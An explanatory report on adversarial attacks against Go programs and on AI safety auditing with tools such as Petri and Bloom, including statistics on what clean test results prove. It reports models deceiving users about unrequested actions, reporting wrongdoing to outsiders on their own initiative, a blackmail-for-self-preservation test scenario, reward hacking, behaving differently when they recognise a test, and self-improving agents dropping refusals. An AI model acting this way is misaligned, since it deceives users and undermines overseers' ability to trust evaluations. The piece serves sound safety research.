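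This "cyclic" adversary won all of its 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to beat any human. Even with ten million visits, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and less than 2% as many games. A version with about half that training won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about 1/48 as much computation to evaluate a position.

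The adversary was still bad at Go. Winning 97% of its games against KataGo would put it about 600 Elo points above KataGo, but it lost to human amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily, so no set of ratings can fit all three results.

Other Go programs had the same weakness as KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which play at a superhuman level. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

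### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first) from hand-written positions based on the attack. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others.

In the second defence, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the third, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small patches, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

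The table gives the results for newly trained adversaries. The last column compares the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier version it started from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
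| Hand-written positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
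| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row has 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training cost.

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from taking a stone back. The other attacks in the table are variants of the original ring. People find the differences between them minor, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can defend against all of them almost every time.

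The nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack. With 256 visits, it quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games. The separately trained adversary also won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But the hardened program had become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

The relative compute in the last row is high mostly because the vision transformer had received so little training. It still played at the level of top humans when given enough search. It was also vulnerable, so the convolutional design can't be the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program may have little incentive to explore unusual positions when its opponent is always equally strong and judges positions the same way.

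A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or whether someone could always train a new adversary with a new exploit. The table fits the second possibility better but doesn't settle the question. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. Producing that collection is difficult, because finding the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

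Their tests stop at the May 2024 network, so the win rates may not hold for current versions of KataGo. More recent work studies related problems. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested self-play on Connect Four and Chomp, two games simple enough that researchers know the perfect moves. The programs played well but still made decisive mistakes, usually long before the loss became visible. An extra training signal based on the rule behind perfect play helped, but no one knows such a rule for Go.

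### A league with opponents that look for weaknesses

Before anyone published the attack on KataGo, DeepMind had tried to build more variety into the training of AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Strategies in the game often beat one another in cycles, which makes forgetting a risk, as in the co-evolution experiments. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that human players avoid this partly by practising with friends who try to expose their flaws.

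Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of 12 agents that plays this role:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, learn to beat everyone. They play themselves and saved copies of all the league's agents, and meet the opponents they lose to most often.
- Three main exploiters train only to beat the main agents. An exploiter that is losing badly first practises on older versions, weighted by learnability, with its chance of winning as the success rate.
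- Six league exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league.

The exploiters don't have to be good all-round players. The league regularly saves copies of them as future opponents. It then resets the main exploiters, and sometimes the league exploiters, to their starting point so that they search for new weaknesses.

In a smaller experiment on one map, the main agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. Agents with similar ratings can still differ widely in how well they do against their hardest opponent. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated 1,519, only 21 points below agents that also played past versions, but their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other group.

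After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But some of the league's variety came from human games. Every agent started by imitating them, and training continued to reward human strategies or nudge agents towards them. In the smaller experiment, agents trained without any human data had a rating of just 149.

The league also didn't show that AlphaStar was free of exploitable weaknesses. It played anonymously, and its opponents had no chance to study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, could still spot weaknesses, and the AI researcher Dave Churchill told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. For a fairer comparison with KataGo, researchers would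 freeze AlphaStar and train a new adversary against it.

### Variety and computing power

KataGo's self-play seems to have lacked variety more than computing power. The adversary used a smaller network, far fewer games and almost the same learning method, yet within months it found a weakness that KataGo's much longer training had missed. The main difference was that the adversary was trained to beat one frozen program, so it could specialise in a single mistake, however badly it played otherwise. In self-play, a strategy survives only if it works against an opponent that is also learning.

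Each win by the adversary is also a valid test that KataGo fails, and anyone can confirm this from the rules of Go without knowing the best move. As with a dreambreaker, a win is good evidence for rejecting a new version, but a failure to win is much weaker evidence for accepting it. The hardened KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, then lost to a new one that took a twentieth as much compute to train.

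Computing power still matters, because each search for a new weakness uses some of it. Simply adding more opponents may not provide enough variety. In the nine-round defence, each adversary started from the one before, and all of them used rings.

### Strength in normal play

This doesn't mean that the Elo ratings were wrong about ordinary games. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a three-game match in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. The organisers gave Shin two extra stones at the start and more thinking time, because people can no longer compete with the program on even terms. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by avoiding fights and securing territory. Observers had thought that even one win would be a success.

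The forum post argues that no Go program is truly superhuman if strong players can beat it reliably with a known trick. That definition is reasonable for someone who must rely on the program against a hostile opponent. The ratings are still good evidence of whether this year's network finds better moves than last year's in normal games. But they did not reveal the ring attack, and neither did about three years of public use by professionals and enthusiasts. Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited it before.

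## Evidence from safety tests written and run by AI models

Like KataGo, a language model can do well on ordinary tests and still have failures too rare or unusual to show up in them. People can't write and read enough tests to look for all of these failures, so developers now have AI models invent test situations, play the user and grade the results.

### What a clean result establishes

A skill score estimates how often something common happens, so a few thousand tests are usually enough. If a system solves 2,700 of 3,000 tasks, its true success rate is probably within about one percentage point of 90%. A safety test has to put an upper limit on the rate of an event that may never happen during testing.

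If each test has probability p of producing a failure, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so n clean tests rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%, and a single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean tests.

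The limit holds only for inputs like those tested, and only if the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses one failure in five, 3,000 tests with no detected failures give a limit of 0.125%. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found widespread shortcomings. It recommends mapping what a benchmark can and can't measure, and developing better ways to express risk as a probability.

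### Searching for rare failures

Testers need fewer tests if they choose them well. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker who decides that one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, showing that a self-driving car crashes less than once per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

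The experiments used a simulated car and humanoid robot, and the robot had to stay on its feet. The robot trained for about 300,000 episodes, after which a typical version fell once in 110,000 episodes. Testers who drew starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, so testing would take longer than training.

Earlier versions of the robot had fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues used those falls to train a neural network that predicts how likely the robot is to fall from a given starting position. They then drew a batch of random positions, ran the finished robot from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The median search took 33 runs to find a fall instead of 110,000. For the car, it took 5 runs instead of 1,000.

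Tests chosen in this way overstate the failure rate, so the researchers weight each failure to compensate. If the search picks a position 100 times as often as it would come up by chance, a fall from that position counts as a hundredth of a fall. With this correction, they needed 15,000 runs to estimate the robot's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. When they compared 50 versions of the robot, random testing couldn't rank 36 of them because none of the 36 fell in its runs.

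The method assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. If a self-improving system develops an entirely new kind of failure, the predictor has no earlier examples to learn from. The method also needs a clear signal of failure, such as a fall or a collision recorded by a simulator. There is no comparable signal for when a language model has misled its user.

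### How Petri and Bloom work

For language models, another model usually has to provide that signal. Anthropic released two open-source tools that work this way, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December 2025. Petri explores many situations to see what a model does in them, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. As Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains, Bloom now runs on top of Petri. An audit has five steps:

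1. A person either describes a situation to test or names a behavior, such as self-preservation. If the person names a behavior, Bloom's scenario writer produces the situations and a scoring guide from 1 to 10.
2. An auditor model starts a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target uses, such as the contents of a company's emails.
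3. The auditor adapts to the target's replies. In Petri, it can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception or sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The scenario writer and the auditor together act as the generator, the target is the solver, and the judge is the verifier. One of Petri's scenarios tests whether the target will use blackmail to preserve its goals when it is an agent overseeing email at a fictional company.

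Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models tend to sabotage AI research. In May 2026, with version 3, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. The new version lets users change the auditor and the target separately. It also has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model inside the coding software people use it with, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*.

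### Checking the tools against people

An audit's reliability depends on how accurately its judge scores transcripts. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with scores from 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that it ranked the transcripts in the same order as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next with 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often on very low and very high scores, which is useful because Bloom's main measure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

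These correlations probably overstate the two Claude models' performance, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions after studying those models' mistakes. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviors, so each behavior has only three or four transcripts.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom could detect behaviors they had planted. They gave Claude models hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or growing cheerfulness, and ran Bloom on these and on ordinary copies. Bloom clearly separated the instructed models from the ordinary ones for every quirk except self-promotion, where the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The hidden instructions described each quirk in the same words that Bloom received, so the experiment shows that Bloom can measure a behavior someone has already described but doesn't show that it can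 discover an unknown one.

The results also depend on the auditor. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the model instructed to grow more cheerful scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model, while with other auditors the difference was about six points. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor was bad at drawing out the behavior.

Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to decide whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, because the judge may not be able to tell. Bloom's simulated tools also can't reveal behavior that depends on real consequences.

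### What the audits found

The first published Petri study covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. In some scenarios, the model worked inside a fictional organisation whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic found that several models tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, especially when their instructions gave them a lot of freedom. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that these models may be guided more by familiar story patterns than by a consistent wish to prevent harm.

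Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the set to 181 scenarios. Two auditors each ran every scenario once, and three judges scored all 362 transcripts for each target. Newer models generally did better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall and rarely deceived users or helped with harmful requests. Grok 4 deceived users more often than the others, typically by taking an action that nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it when questioned.

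These scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on which scenarios people chose to include. They also can't support a strong claim of safety. Even if all 362 transcripts for a model had been clean and counted as independent tests, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.8% on the failure rate. Each scenario was audited twice, so the number of independent tests is arguably 181, which raises the limit to about 1.7%.

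### Tests that the target recognises

Even these limits depend on the target behaving in tests as it does in ordinary use. Anthropic states that many capable models can recognize a test and change their behavior. When Gupta and colleagues ran four of Bloom's benchmarks on 16 models, only Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly wrote that they seemed to be in a test. In the first Petri study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behavior, slightly below GPT-5's, but Anthropic notes that its tendency to speculate about being tested complicates the comparison.

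For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios to make them more believable and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, the two changes reduced Claude models' spoken signs of recognizing a test by a median of 47.3%. The rewritten scenarios alone reduced them by 21.7%, and the filter alone by 37.2%.

Another way to measure realism is to compare an audit transcript with a real one and see which looks more genuine. If the two were indistinguishable, the audit transcript would be chosen half the time. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that transcripts from audits for reward hacking, where a model meets the letter of a task but not its purpose, were chosen in only 4.6% of comparisons. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised this to 32.8%.

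The evidence that models recognize tests is stronger than the evidence that this changes their behavior. Kissane and colleagues found that making audits more realistic did not significantly change how often models cheated. In Petri 2.0, rates of misaligned behavior also stayed broadly similar for most models. Several took fewer unrequested actions, but Anthropic thinks they probably overlooked opportunities that had become less obvious. However, Gupta and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 showed less bias towards itself in conversations where it seemed more aware of being tested. Excluding the conversations with the most awareness slightly raised the measured rate of bias. This is only a correlation, and a clumsy scenario could both reveal the test and fail to produce the bias.

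Most of these figures count only the cases where a model says it recognizes a test. Anthropic expects more realistic audits to reduce silent recognition too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. Silent recognition could greatly raise the rule of three's upper limit on a model's failure rate. If a model recognizes 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 150 of 3,000 clean results are evidence about its ordinary behavior, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 2%.

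### Safety before and after self-training

A system that improves itself needs new safety tests after each change, because a change that makes it more skilled can also make it less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety of several systems before and after they improved themselves.

Shao and colleagues tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that had trained on their own programming problems with the Absolute Zero method. All of them gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after the training, although the problems they had written contained nothing explicitly harmful. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps on two of the smaller models and tested safety every 10 steps, it tended to fall as training went on. The same method had raised coding scores in the CompassPlay rerun, so a gate that checked only coding would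 have approved the change.

An agent that operates a computer changed in a similar way after training on tasks chosen from its own recent failures. It began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and click links to phishing sites it had previously avoided.

Safety also fell in agents whose parameters stayed the same. Shao and colleagues gave requests for harmful code to two such systems. One was a coding agent that had saved lessons from earlier, ordinary programming tasks. In the other, an automatic search had redesigned the sequence of steps the agent followed.

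| What changed | Result | Before | After | After adding a caution to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new sequence of steps, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and combined them. The combining step favored more detailed attempts, so for harmful requests it sometimes selected a working program over a harmless imitation.

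Safety can also fall suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent with memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60 its rate of unsafe behavior had jumped, though a safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

The repairs helped only partly. The cautions in the table were instructions for the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and for the second system to consider safety when combining answers. For an Absolute Zero model, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

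These experiments don't show that writing one's own problems is especially dangerous, because other kinds of training can have the same effect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened a model's safety. But a system that updates itself without supervision may go through many rounds of training before anyone checks its safety.

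### When the judge changes too

If the judge is a model that also gets updated, a change in the safety score may come from the system or from the judge. Suppose the old judge flags 10% of the old system's answers as unsafe, while the new judge flags 4% of the old system's answers and 6% of the new system's. The drop from 10% to 6% makes the system look safer, but only because the new judge is more lenient. Measured by the new judge alone, the system has become less safe, since the share of flagged answers rose from 4% to 6%.

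Gong and colleagues recommend keeping old versions of the system, rescoring them with each new judge, and scoring successive versions with one fixed judge. But a fixed judge may miss new kinds of failure, so testers also need new judges and tests. The Red Queen Gödel Machine checks its changing evaluators against human labels, but people can't label a kind of failure that no one has thought of.

The survey lists safety evaluation under a changing judge among its open problems. One difficulty is that nobody knows how many kinds of failure a system has, so an audit that finds 20 might have missed one or a thousand. Another is that nobody knows how independent the test-writer, the system and the judge must be for their results to support a claim of safety.

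### Reducing known failures and judging new ideas

Two results from August 2026 give different impressions of how far AI models can take over safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models without weakening the models' general abilities. The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured how well each proposal worked.

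The agents succeeded on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, their best methods also worked on safety benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, in Petri audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had practised on. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents tested repeatedly, so the number of attempts may explain part of the difference.

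The unseen benchmarks and the Petri audits make it less likely that the agents had only learned to raise particular scores. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed, which means someone had already worked out what to look for and how to score it.

Choosing which research to do has no such benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs. Nobody could say for certain which proposal was better, so the team counted the one that experienced researchers preferred as the right answer. Anthropic explains that the team looked for cases where these researchers agreed.

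The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so even the best model may have had little skill at this.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed, so a model with better judgement than theirs might get a low score. Still, the two results are consistent. The agents did well when they had a score to improve, but models did poorly when they had to judge which research was worth doing. The agents in Aspire were similarly weak at choosing their own tests.

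### Wide coverage and shared blind spots

The main argument for model-written tests is that people can't cover enough situations by hand. With Petri, a researcher can test an idea about a model's behavior with a few minutes of work, because the auditor builds the environment and plays the other characters. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and generate four benchmarks with Bloom. When an audit catches a model lying, a person can confirm it by reading the transcript, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the judge.

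An audit that finds no problems requires more trust than one that finds some. Anthropic acknowledges that using current models as auditors fundamentally limits how effective the tests can be. An auditor that shares a target's mistaken assumption may never create a situation that exposes it, and a judge with the same assumption may miss the error in the transcript. KataGo's self-play opponents had a similar limitation. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI agents is trying to deceive anyone.

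Using models from different companies may help. Petri 2.0 used auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judges from those two companies and Google. If three judges each miss 20% of failures, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given failure 0.8% of the time. If they have identical blind spots, that rises to 20%. The real figure is probably in between, because, as Gong and colleagues point out, models that share training data may share biases. Testers can estimate this figure by having people label a sample of transcripts, including some that every judge passed, but this won't reveal failures that people also overlook.
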